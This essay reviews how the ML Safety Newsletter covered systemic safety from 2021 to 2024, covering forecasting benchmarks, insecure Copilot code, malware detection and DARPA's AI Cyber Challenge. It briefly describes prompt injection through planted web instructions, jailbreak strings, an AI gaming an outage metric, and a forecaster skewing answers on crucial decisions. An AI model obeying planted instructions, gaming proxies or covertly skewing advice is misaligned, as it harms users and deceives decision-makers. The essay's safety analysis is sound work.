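# Systemic safety in the ML Safety Newsletter, 2021 to 2024

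## What systemic safety meant and where it appeared in the newsletter

The ML Safety Newsletter is a free online newsletter about research on the safety of machine learning (ML), in which software learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Dan Hendrycks started it in 2021, when he was a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. He now directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit organisation that publishes it. In the first issue, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he called the newsletter part of "a larger community building effort". He wanted to report on experimental safety work in a form "palatable to the broader machine learning research community", most of whom did not specialise in safety.

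He also promised an issue a month, but he had dropped the word "monthly" by issue 2, and the first ten issues took about two years. By issue 8, in early 2023, "CAIS is writing" had replaced "I am writing" in the standing introduction, and in issue 9 "accessible" replaced "palatable". The readership stayed technical. In April 2023 CAIS launched a separate publication on policy and events, the AI Safety Newsletter, and on its page CAIS recommends the older newsletter "For highly technical safety news".

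### The four problem areas

Hendrycks sorted papers by a scheme from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda he had written with three co-authors from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. The paper lists four problems as ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. To see how they differ, suppose that a power company lets an AI system decide, minute by minute, which plants run and where the electricity goes.

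Robustness research would help the system keep making sensible decisions during an ice storm worse than any in its training data, or when somebody feeds it doctored meter readings. Monitoring research would alert the control room when the system meets strange conditions or starts behaving oddly, and would give staff a confidence figure they can trust, so they know when to override the system. Alignment research concerns the system's goals. If the company rewards it for a low count of reported outages, it may learn to cut off neighbourhoods where people seldom report them. Researchers call this proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a measure but badly on what the measure was meant to represent.

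Even if all of that went right, the power could still go out. Intruders might take over the controls through old billing software on the same network, or the managers might misread a developing crisis and order the system to do something rash. Someone working on systemic safety would build an ML tool that finds and patches the vulnerability in the billing software, or one that gives the managers a better forecast. Either tool would leave the model that runs the grid unchanged and change only its surroundings.

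The areas overlap, though. Hendrycks and colleagues list malware detection as an open problem in monitoring, use malware detectors that attackers can evade as an example of poor robustness, and, under the fourth area, recommend using ML to detect malicious code. A paper on malware could therefore fit under any of three headings, which limits how much we can infer from the number of items the newsletter put under each.

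### From "external" to "systemic" safety

In the newsletter's first issue, the fourth area was called "external safety". Hendrycks and colleagues also changed the name in their paper, and one version has "systemic safety" in the abstract, summary table and appendix but "external safety" in the heading and text of the section itself. That version cites PixMix, an image-processing paper from December 2021, so the change was not finished before then. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) used only the new name by June 2022, so the switch was completed within those six months or so.

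Little else changed with the name. "External context" became "larger context", and a suggestion that ML could help find bugs by generating unexpected inputs to programs was dropped. No reason was given for the new name. A plausible explanation is that it came from safety engineering, whose vocabulary Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted. They define a systemic hazard as one that comes from the broader sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. "External" is the wrong word for the power company's managers and its billing software if they are parts of the system.

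The rationale for the area was the same under both names. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that ML systems are more likely to fail or be misdirected when they operate in an insecure or turbulent setting. They identified two research programmes.

One is ML for cybersecurity. ML systems run alongside ordinary software, so a flaw in that software can give an attacker control of the ML system. Some models may also be too dangerous to spread, and their owners will need to keep them on secure computers. ML could also make attacks cheaper. Hacking takes specialised skill, but if someone could adapt a leading model to do it, far more people could attack, and faster. The authors worried that attackers would have many nearly free options while defenders struggled to keep up, so they asked researchers to stick to clearly defensive techniques: detecting intruders, finding flaws in code, predicting the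 next phase of an attack and, eventually, writing patches. They admitted that the severity of the risk was speculative.

The other programme is better decision-making. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* draws a comparison with the Cold War, when nuclear weapons were a dependable technology but misunderstanding and political turbulence still produced several close calls. A reliable AI system could be similarly dangerous in the hands of a confused government. The paper proposes ML systems that forecast events, and advisory systems that raise considerations a decision-maker has missed, for instance by pointing to similar past cases or to how often such events usually happen. It also warns that leaders might rely too heavily on a forecasting tool, or take bigger risks because they had one.

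The paper left the list open-ended, mentioning tools to help regulators audit the ML industry and ML that helps people cooperate as possible additions. It called policy and governance work integral to safe deployment and conceded that "techno-solutionism has limitations", but kept to empirical ML research because its expected readers were mostly technical. Its definition of systemic safety research therefore includes ML tools for auditing companies but excludes work on the laws that require the audits.

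The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later broadened this somewhat. According to its *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, the area aims to make the world better equipped to handle AI by improving "sociotechnical factors like decision making ability and safety culture". The course has three lectures on the area, covering decision-making, cyberdefense and cooperative AI, which had been only a candidate in the paper. The tools are still ML tools, but safety culture is a much broader target than a software flaw. A short summary by Hendrycks (2023), also titled *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, returned to the original two programmes, cybersecurity and informed decision-making.

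An appendix to the half-renamed version divides the four areas into twelve problems and rates each from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much progress research could be expected to bring). ML for cybersecurity got two dots for importance and was the only problem to get three for both neglectedness and tractability. Decision-making got two dots in every category. Hendrycks and colleagues called the ratings a rough sketch, but they evidently saw cyberdefense as the better problem for a researcher to take up.

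### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The case for giving the surroundings an area of their own rests on a way of breaking down risk that CAIS taught in its course. Hendrycks and Mazeika set it out as

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and the term in the equation covers both how severe it is and how common. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them on contact. A chemical plant can reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by locating far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. The multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the equation isn't meant to produce a real number from real measurements.

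Each of the other three areas lowers one factor. Robustness lowers vulnerability, because a sturdier model is less affected by a given shock. Monitoring lowers exposure, because operators who see a hazard early can avoid it. Alignment lowers the hazard the model itself poses. According to Hendrycks and Mazeika, systemic safety lowers all three factors for risks that come from the wider system.

Hendrycks and colleagues used a wet floor to illustrate the four areas in a footnote to their paper. A warning sign represents monitoring, and a young and sturdy body represents robustness. Systemic safety is represented by a fan that dries the floor, which acts only on the hazard.

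In between, Hendrycks and Mazeika began to rely on the systems view of accidents. On the older view, an accident has a root cause that sets off a chain of events, and safety work means breaking the chain. On the systems view, many conditions contribute at once and affect each other, including safety culture, the safety team's budget, competition, leaders' judgement and regulation. The Boeing 737 MAX, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a warning in their introduction, is a good example. Boeing was trying to keep pace with its competitors, made unsafe design choices and put pressure on inspectors, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Competitive pressure made the aircraft more hazardous and also weakened the checks that should have kept passengers off it. Systemic safety acts on the whole system in the sense that relieving a pressure like this would improve several factors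 together.

Some invented numbers show why that matters, if the equation is treated as ordinary arithmetic. Say the power company faces 10 serious break-in attempts a year (hazard). One in five reaches the computers that control the grid (exposure), and half of those cause a blackout (vulnerability). That makes 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 blackout a year. A robustness project that halves the vulnerability brings it down to 0.5. Suppose instead that better-defended software and better-informed managers cut each factor by only 30 per cent, because fewer gangs try, fewer attempts get through, and staff contain more of those that do. The result is 7 × 0.14 × 0.35, or about 0.34 blackouts a year, so the three smaller cuts prevent more blackouts than the single large one. Alignment does not help in this example, since the hazard comes from criminals and not from the model's goals.

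That conclusion depends entirely on the 30 per cent figure. The equation shows that broad improvements compound, but it gives no reason to think that a particular ML tool will produce any.

An oil and gas engineer who took the course raised a related doubt in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. CAIS describes safety as a stack of barriers, each catching what the others miss. The engineer accepted that systemic safety helps in general but did not think it "a barrier on its own", and was unsure how cyberdefense helps to align AI with human values. Thomas Woodside, who had worked on the course, replied that some kinds of systemic safety are barriers, such as stopping attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models. That seems right for cyberdefense but is harder to say of forecasting, since a forecast helps only if somebody reads it, believes it and acts differently. The simplest answer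 to the question about human values is that cyberdefense is meant to stop attackers rather than instil values, because even a perfectly aligned model is dangerous once a thief controls it.

The engineer also disliked the equation and preferred the probability of an event times the severity of its consequences. Hendrycks's later textbook starts with that two-factor version in its section *Risk Decomposition*, before introducing exposure and vulnerability.

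### What the newsletter carried

The fourth area got very little space at first. In issue 1, Hendrycks featured one paper each on robustness, monitoring and alignment, with an illustration and at least a paragraph of explanation for each. The section "Recent External Safety Papers" had just two links, each with one line of text. One led to an analysis of security holes in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, and the other to "An ML system for improved decision making". These match the paper's two programmes, although the Copilot study documents a problem that ML creates rather than a use of ML to fix one.

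Further down, under "Other News", the newsletter pointed readers to a call for proposals from the National Science Foundation, a US government funder of basic research. Hendrycks noted that one of its themes, Trustworthy AI, overlapped with many ML safety topics, and that two others, AI for Decision Making and Intelligent Agents for Next-Generation Cybersecurity, were relevant to external safety. The call was arguably more useful to researchers than the two links, because it offered public money for both halves of the area.

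The heading then disappeared for three issues. Issue 2 has an item called "Mathematical Reasoning Forecasting", but it is about how well the language models of the day solved mathematics problems, not about helping institutions foresee events. Issue 3 covers only robustness, monitoring and alignment. In issue 4, Hendrycks linked to a paper on whether showing people a model's true confidence helps them make better decisions, and filed it under monitoring. The area returned under its new name in issue 5, a list of prizes. A notice for a research workshop in that issue defines systemic safety as using ML to address broader risks in how people handle ML systems, "such as cyberattacks".

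This account is based on issues 1 to 10. It leaves out issues 11 to 13, which came out between late 2023 and mid-2025. For issues 6 to 10, the table groups items by topic, regardless of the heading they appeared under.

| Issue | Date | Heading for the fourth area | Relevant items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autumn 2021 | "Recent External Safety Papers" | Two links (Copilot's insecure code; ML for decisions). National Science Foundation call under "Other News" |
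| 2 | Around the end of 2021 | None | Under "Other News": grants from the funder Open Philanthropy, partly for measuring and forecasting AI risks |
| 3 | Early 2022 | None | None |
| 4 | Mid-2022 | None | One link on human decisions, under monitoring |
| 5 | September 2022 | "Systemic Safety", in a workshop notice | Definition of the term; a prize tied to Autocast, a forecasting benchmark, under "Improve Institutional Decision-Making with ML" |
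| 6–7 | Late 2022 to early 2023 | By subject | Fuller reports on papers, including one on forecasting world events |
| 8 | Early 2023 | By subject | Using law to inform AI |
| 9 | April 2023 | By subject | Verifying large training runs; security threats from language models connected to outside services |
| 10 | September 2023 | By subject | Verifying which data a model was trained on; an overview of catastrophic risks |

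The newsletter's reliance on conference papers partly explains its thin start on systemic safety. Issues 1 and 3 were roundups of papers from big ML conferences, and ML for cybersecurity's three-dot rating for neglectedness meant that such conferences published few papers on it. This can't be the full explanation, because in issue 4 Hendrycks had a paper about human decision-making and put it elsewhere. But it is some reason not to read the missing heading as a loss of interest, particularly since forecasting got its own prize notice in the next issue.

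The later items are different. Checking how a company trained its model is close to the auditing tools that the paper mentions in passing, but it is neither cyberdefense nor forecasting. By issue 16 (2025), the newsletter had dropped the four headings and went paper by paper. Issue 18, which opens with *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, has the same format.

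## Forecasting, better beliefs and institutional decisions

In issue 1, the decision-making programme had amounted to one link. It got its first full report in issue 6, in late 2022. There the editors of the ML Safety Newsletter described Autocast, a benchmark for forecasting world events. They opened with an argument close to the one that Hendrycks and colleagues had made in 2021. Laid out in steps, it runs:

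1. Political leaders sometimes have to decide very quickly, with little foresight and "where passions are inflamed", and people in that position make terrible mistakes.
2. Humanity has come closest to global catastrophe in such situations, including the Cuban Missile Crisis.
3. ML systems that forecast events would give leaders more foresight.
4. Leaders with more foresight would make fewer rash decisions, so the risk of catastrophe would fall.

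Issue 6 cites no studies of how leaders decide, but there is good evidence that political foresight is poor. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. They weren't in a crisis, so Tetlock's results don't measure how much worse people get when they have to hurry.

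The Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 standoff over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, supports only part of the argument. It shows that leaders can bring the world close to nuclear war, but not that a better forecast would have kept them further from it. Issue 6 doesn't identify any decision that such a forecast would have changed, and the US and Soviet governments resolved the crisis without war.

The claim about ML systems was the one that researchers could test directly.

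### Autocast

Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, built Autocast to test whether language models could do the work of human forecasters. Hendrycks was a co-author, so the newsletter was covering its founder's research. The team collected 6,707 questions from the public forecasting tournaments Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell. Participants give probabilities, revise them as news comes in, and are scored once the answer is known.

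Some of the questions are true or false, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021. Others are multiple choice (how many vacancies would arise on the US Supreme Court that year) or ask for a number or a date (when the US-Canada border would reopen). Nearly half of the questions had no answer yet. The test set used 907 questions that resolved between mid-2021 and mid-2022, plus reversed copies of some true/false questions to balance the true and false answers.

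Since those events were already over, a model that had read about them could answer from memory, a problem called leakage. To prevent it, Zou and colleagues supplied more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date, and a model could search only the articles published before a question closed or resolved. The underlying language model, T5, was trained on text written before 2020, so it couldn't have learned the answers in training either.

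The strongest system, FiD Static, retrieved the ten most relevant articles and read them together with the question. Another, FiD Temporal, read one article for each day the question was open and updated its forecast daily. Its training targets combined the real outcomes with the human crowd's daily forecasts.

| Question type | Chance | Largest FiD Static model | Human crowd | Share of the gap covered |
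|---|---|---|---|---|
| True/false (% correct) | 50.0 | 65.4 | 92.4 | 36% |
| Multiple choice (% correct) | 22.1 | 35.8 | 81.0 | 23% |
| Numerical (average error, lower is better) | 34.5 | 19.9 | 8.5 | 56% |

Issue 6 gave rounded true/false results of 65 per cent for the model, 92 per cent for "human experts" and 50 per cent for chance. The model therefore covered 15 of the 42 points between chance and the humans, a little over a third. A T5 model of the same size got 60 per cent with no articles to read, so most of the improvement over chance did not depend on the news.

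"Human experts" is also a loose description. The 92 per cent is the score for all the participants' combined forecast, taken just before each question closed. Combined forecasts are often better than individual ones, and much of the relevant news is out by the closing date. The comparison is reasonable because the models could search up to the same point, but the figure does not measure how well one person can forecast six months ahead.

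Accuracy also leaves out how sure the forecaster was. Suppose two advisers each give forecasts for ten events, and seven of the ten happen. One adviser says 70 per cent every time and the other says 99 per cent every time. Both leaned towards yes on all ten, so both have an accuracy of 70 per cent. The Brier score separates them. It is the average, over all the questions, of

(stated probability − outcome)²

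where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The cautious adviser gets (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21. The confident one gets (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.99²) ÷ 10, or about 0.29. Somebody who answered 50 per cent to everything would get 0.25, so the confident adviser did worse than a person with no opinion at all.

The cautious adviser is perfectly calibrated, since 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance happened. The most accurate Autocast model was much less well calibrated. Zou and colleagues measured a calibration error of 40 per cent for the largest FiD Static model, against 17 per cent for FiD Temporal and 8 per cent for the crowd. Issue 6 mentioned none of these figures, though leaders deciding whether to act on a warning need to know how far to trust its stated probability.

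Issue 5 of the ML Safety Newsletter had announced a $625,000 competition to improve on these results, beginning with a $100,000 warm-up round that would end on 10 February 2023. The Autocast competition's own page gives a later closing date, 17 April 2023, and in June 2026 it still listed no round after the warm-up. It is unclear what happened to the other $525,000.

### CAIS's forecasting bot

Language models soon became better at forecasting. In March 2024 the AI Safety Newsletter reported on a Berkeley system that searched for news, summarised it and gave a probability. Its developers had fine-tuned it on data from forecasting platforms. Across all the test questions, it was nearly as accurate as the combined forecasts of human crowds, and it beat them when it could choose which questions to answer.

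Six months later CAIS announced its own bot, FiveThirtyNine, described in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). The bot was OpenAI's GPT-4o with a long prompt and a search engine. It searched for articles, listed the key facts, weighed reasons for and against, corrected for the gloominess and sensationalism of news, and checked its tentative probability before giving a final one. On 177 past questions from Metaculus it got 87.7 per cent accuracy, against 87.0 per cent for the site's crowd. Phan and colleagues called it superhuman, reasoning that crowds mostly beat individuals and the bot had matched a crowd. They hoped it would give policymakers impartial probabilities, and they closed with the Carl Sagan line about accumulating power without wisdom that issue 6 had used to introduce Autocast.

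Critics challenged the test within days. CAIS had relied on a search engine's date filter to keep later news out. One of its test questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, searched for that topic with a cutoff of October 2023. The top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. The same commenter later found that the bot's code did look for a tag showing when an article was last updated, but doubted that such tags were reliable. Another commenter argued that articles that turn out to be right attract more readers and rise in the search results, so the rankings give hints about what happened next even if the articles haven't been changed.

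Danny Halawi then ran CAIS's code on 324 different questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the bot improved on that baseline by about half as much as the crowd did. Halawi also found that GPT-4o knew about an event from the end of October 2023, so some answers may have been in its training data. The bot gave one user a 35 per cent chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 but a 30 per cent chance before 2040, which is impossible because the second period includes the first.

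At least one of the critics had a commercial interest. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* accused four papers, including one by Halawi and colleagues, of misleading the public. It opened by declaring that the company sold AI forecasting and would lose much of its work if simple bots were this good. Another commenter complained that nobody had independently repeated Halawi's rerun, which was true. But anyone could check the search-engine problem, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argued that it was general. Later information leaks into tests on past events in many ways, the paper argued, and good results on those tests may not carry over to real forecasting. CAIS's claim to have matched the crowd probably does not stand.

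The remedy is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Issue 16 of the ML Safety Newsletter covered Prophet Arena, a benchmark that does this, from a University of Chicago laboratory and the prediction market Kalshi. Models forecast the outcomes of live markets, and the organisers grade them on calibration and on the profit their bets would make. Most models did better than the average human on Kalshi by both measures, but none did as well as the best humans. This claim was more modest and better supported than the one CAIS had made a year earlier.

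### AI forecasters against the best humans in 2026

Metaculus has run the cleanest comparison of AI and human forecasters. It gives the same live questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and to AI bots, hides the professionals' answers from the bots, and compares the combined forecast of the ten best bots with that of the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. They then caught up, scoring −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). The summer gap is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

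The best individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, down from the nine Metaculus had found in the spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for a small group of people with unusually good forecasting records. In July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford reports that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI system 68.8, and an ordinary person 62.8 on average. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 50, and one who is certain and right every time scores 100, so superforecasters and the best AI system are both much closer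 to uninformed guessing than to perfect prediction.

The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from the ones the AI systems now answer, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch objected that nobody could declare a winner on that basis, and invited the AI companies to compete on the same questions at the same time. Hatch writes for Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in client work, though on a small sample. The objection to ForecastBench is fair, but it applies less to Metaculus, which already runs that sort of contest, although with its own professional forecasters.

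People in the field have changed their minds quickly. A year before publishing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus tournament, and he thought they were close to matching the best humans, though he now works with a company that makes one of these agents. AI systems now seem about level with very good human forecasters on ordinary questions. In 2022, the best Autocast model had covered a third of the distance to that level.

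### From a forecast to a decision

So issue 6 was right that ML could supply foresight, and ML is also much faster than human forecasters. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, while a bot answers almost at once.

A leader in a crisis mostly needs answers to conditional questions, such as "If we blockade the island, does war become more likely?", rather than to questions like "Will there be a war this month?" In tests the Forecasting Research Institute ran about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to order blockades when relations are already bad, so wars might often follow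 blockades that didn't cause them.

Crises also depend on information that no newspaper has printed. Phan and colleagues admitted that their bot had no information about events without articles and did poorly on events that were very recent or whose outcomes were about to be settled. Those conditions are close to the ones issue 6 described. A government could give a newer system its secret reports, but none of these contests measures how well that would work.

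Skill at predicting catastrophes is also very hard to measure, because catastrophes are rare. If the true chance of a nuclear war in some year is 1 per cent, a forecaster who puts it at 0.1 per cent can expect a Brier score only 0.00008 worse than that of someone who gets it right. The gap between CAIS's bot and the crowd in Halawi's rerun was more than 600 times as large. A system could therefore top every leaderboard and still be badly wrong about the events that motivated the research.

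Leaders sometimes act on forecasts. Zou and colleagues note that forecasts of the spread of COVID-19 led to national lockdowns and border closures in 2020, though those were forecasts of a disease, and governments had more than a few hours to act on them. Alexander remarks that it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously. This is his impression, not the finding of a study, but there seems to be little evidence against it for the kind of forecast Autocast tests. He is more hopeful about people working on AI policy. Unfortunately, forecasters have done worst on AI. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, within the year, and AI did solve one in that time.

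Harford has a different worry, that much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it. Tetlock and two co-authors found that people who enter forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarised, probably because it is hard to forecast well with a closed mind. A cabinet that reads a forecast off a screen doesn't get that practice. If rash decisions come more from inflamed passions than from missing information, as issue 6 partly suggests, the practice may matter more than the forecast.

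Forecasting research could also do harm by making AI more capable in general. CAIS raised this risk itself in the March 2024 item in the AI Safety Newsletter. Prediction is central to intelligence, so methods that improve forecasting might improve other abilities too, and CAIS urged researchers to prefer datasets and methods that help only with forecasting. Autocast fits that advice fairly well, and FiveThirtyNine was only a prompt around somebody else's model. Since then, general AI progress has mostly helped forecasting, rather than the reverse. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, puts the benefit of good supporting software at around nine months of progress in the underlying models. These estimates make forecasting research look fairly harmless but also less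 necessary, because waiting nine months would bring much the same improvement without it.

### Consensus and persuasion

Issue 8 of the ML Safety Newsletter described a study in which people gave opinions on political questions, such as whether to reduce speed limits, and a language model wrote statements that the whole group might accept. The participants rated these statements above ones written by humans. The editors noted that the researchers did not seem to have checked whether the model's statements were more watered down, and so less useful as a guide to action. This is a serious gap, since vague statements are easier to agree on.

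The editors put this study of a tool for finding agreement among the alignment papers, as a step towards "aligning models with groups of humans". It could also count as systemic safety, since the 2021 paper listed cooperation as a possible addition. The editors were more interested in making a model's outputs reflect many people's values than in helping a divided parliament agree.

Under "Other Systemic Safety News", issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter linked to an overview of the risks from persuasive AI, including the possibility that it could contribute to a loss of human control, with some suggestions for reducing them. Issue 6 had already proposed that tools for better beliefs could protect people against highly persuasive AI. A well-calibrated forecaster might do that by giving a minister an independent check on a persuasive argument. But the minister would have to trust it, and whoever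 controlled a trusted forecaster could steer decisions by slightly skewing its forecasts. Harford makes a similar point about today's systems, which depend on some of the most powerful companies in the world. A good track record on public questions would not rule out such manipulation, because a forecaster could answer hundreds of them honestly and skew its answer only on a crucial decision.

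## Machine learning for cyberdefense

Users have to do less to benefit from cyberdefense than from forecasting, because a patch works as soon as somebody installs it. Cyberdefense's place in AI safety is less obvious, since people were fixing insecure software long before anyone worried about AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave three reasons in 2021 for using machine learning in cyberdefense: AI systems could be stolen or taken over, attacks could become cheaper, and attacks on power grids and other infrastructure threaten international security. The third reason matters to systemic safety because governments make their most pivotal decisions in a crisis. By September 2026, the Center for AI Safety was making this point more strongly in its AI Safety Newsletter, writing that an AI that could attack critical infrastructure from start to finish on its own might amount to "a new superweapon"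 that is easier to acquire than a nuclear bomb.

The argument about theft is the most specific to AI, and it mainly supports securing the computers that hold powerful models. The other two arguments support securing almost any important software, so they make the subject very broad.

### Defending with AI and defending AI

The newsletter classed two kinds of work as systemic safety. One uses AI to defend other systems, for example by searching a hospital's software for flaws. The other protects AI systems themselves, for example by stopping strangers from hijacking an AI assistant. The 2021 paper had mostly proposed tools of the first kind.

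In issue 9 of the ML Safety Newsletter, the editors described a survey of threats to language models that can search the web, control other applications or run code. An attacker could plant instructions on a public web page for a model to find and obey, or get a model to leak its user's private data. The editors concluded that companies should be very cautious about letting models read from and write to untrusted services. They also linked to a new Microsoft tool that uses ML for cyberdefense. They gave no results for it and said only that such tools are needed so that defenses keep up as attackers adopt ML.

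The survey could also have gone under robustness. In issue 10 the Center for AI Safety described strings of text that make chatbots drop their safeguards, and placed them outside the systemic safety section. Hostile text causes the problem in both cases. In issue 10 the user types it, but in issue 9 it comes from a stranger and reaches the model only because a company connected the model to the web. The surrounding system is therefore part of the cause, so it was reasonable for the editors to put the survey under systemic safety.

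### Insecure code from Copilot

*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a study of Copilot that issue 1 of the ML Safety Newsletter called "a thorough analysis", deals with new flaws that AI introduces into software. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs and had Copilot suggest up to 25 ways to complete each one. They then checked the results with an automatic scanner, or by hand where scanning wasn't enough. About 40 per cent of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable.

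In one scenario, Copilot had to turn three random numbers into text. Its top suggestion reserved 32 characters for each number, but the text could be longer, and the excess would spill into neighbouring memory. Such errors sometimes let an attacker take control of a program. In the main experiment, which covered 18 common types of weakness, Copilot's top suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of 54 scenarios. It did worse in C, where programmers manage memory themselves, than in Python.

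Copilot predicts the most likely continuation of a program, which may not be the safest, and it learned from public code full of mistakes. It seemed to suggest safer code when the existing code was safe. When Pearce and colleagues asked it for code to check whether a user was a moderator, 11 of 22 suggestions had login details written into the program, where anyone who sees the code can read them. When the unfinished program already loaded its database password safely, only 1 of 22 did.

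The researchers chose situations in which a careless answer would contain a flaw, so the 40 per cent figure doesn't apply to all Copilot code. But they tested each program for only one weakness and counted doubtful cases as safe. They didn't give the same tasks to human programmers, so the study doesn't show whether Copilot was worse than the people using it. A later study by Fu and colleagues is a better guide to everyday code because it examined Copilot snippets in real GitHub projects. It found security issues in 24.5 per cent of the JavaScript snippets, according to *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025). The same review concludes that newer versions of Copilot still produced insecure code.

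### A malware detector and the base rate

Issue 6 of the ML Safety Newsletter has one line on a malware detector with "state-of-the-art 97% binary accuracy". "Binary" means the detector only had to classify apps as malicious or harmless.

In *Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Malware Detection*, Seneviratne, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2022) turned the code of Android apps into pictures, using its bytes as pixels. They hid three quarters of each picture and trained a model to fill in the rest. This training is called self-supervised because the pictures themselves supply the right answers, which saves a lot of labour because an expert needs about ten hours to analyse one malicious program. They then trained the model further to label the apps.

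Their dataset had about 1.26 million apps, and only 79,000 or so were harmless. A program that called every app malicious would therefore have been right 94 per cent of the time. Seneviratne and colleagues also reported an average recall of 89 per cent, which is the average of the share of malware caught (*m*) and the share of harmless apps correctly passed (*h*). The two results together give

0.94*m* + 0.06*h* = 0.97

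(*m* + *h*) ÷ 2 = 0.89

so *m* is about 0.98 and *h* about 0.80. The detector caught nearly all the malware, but it also flagged about one harmless app in five.

Now suppose that an app shop receives 10,000 new apps and 1 per cent of them are malicious. The detector catches 98 of the 100 malicious apps and flags 1,980 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged app is really malware is

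98 ÷ (98 + 1,980) ≈ 5%

The shop's staff would see about 20 false alarms for every real one. Overall accuracy would drop to 80 per cent, whereas a detector that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate. Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for detectors with few false alarms in their section on monitoring, because people start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

The shop could reduce false alarms by flagging only the apps the model is surest about, or by retraining it on a realistic mix of malware and harmless apps, but it would probably miss more malware. On the same data, the method scored 0.878 on a measure that combines precision and recall, slightly above the best rival's 0.864. It is hard to judge how useful a detector would be from its accuracy without knowing the proportion of malware in the test.

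### The AI Cyber Challenge

In issue 10, CAIS linked to a competition with $20 million in prizes for using language models to find and fix security flaws. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organised it with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. The prizes later grew to $29.5 million.

Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe how it worked. For about 143 hours the teams' systems analysed real open-source software with no human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so that the language models couldn't have learned about them in training. A system earned points for an input that triggered a flaw, for example by crashing the program, and more points for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking anything else. Late submissions earned less, and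 too many wrong ones reduced a team's score.

The semifinal figures below come from DARPA (2024) and the final ones from ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

| Planted flaws | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |

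Teams in the final patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68 per cent, although DARPA describes that figure as the share of identified flaws that they patched. Some sources give lower percentages because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws. On either count, the systems got much better at finding flaws in a year but only somewhat better at fixing the ones they found.

The teams also found real flaws that nobody had planted. The organisers announced 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them. All the patches were for Java programs, and CyberScoop reported that the systems fixed none of the real flaws in C. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of which were patched.

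DARPA's headline cost was about $152 per successful task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a task could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle of these, and the teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models. Dividing that total by $152 gives about 2,400 successes, which seems far too many for 63 flaws, so the average probably includes many duplicates. (One team's failing system produced over 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.) The total comes to about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. One good system working alone should cost less, since the seven teams duplicated each other's work. Both figures are far below the largest bug bounties (rewards companies pay to people who report flaws), which run to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

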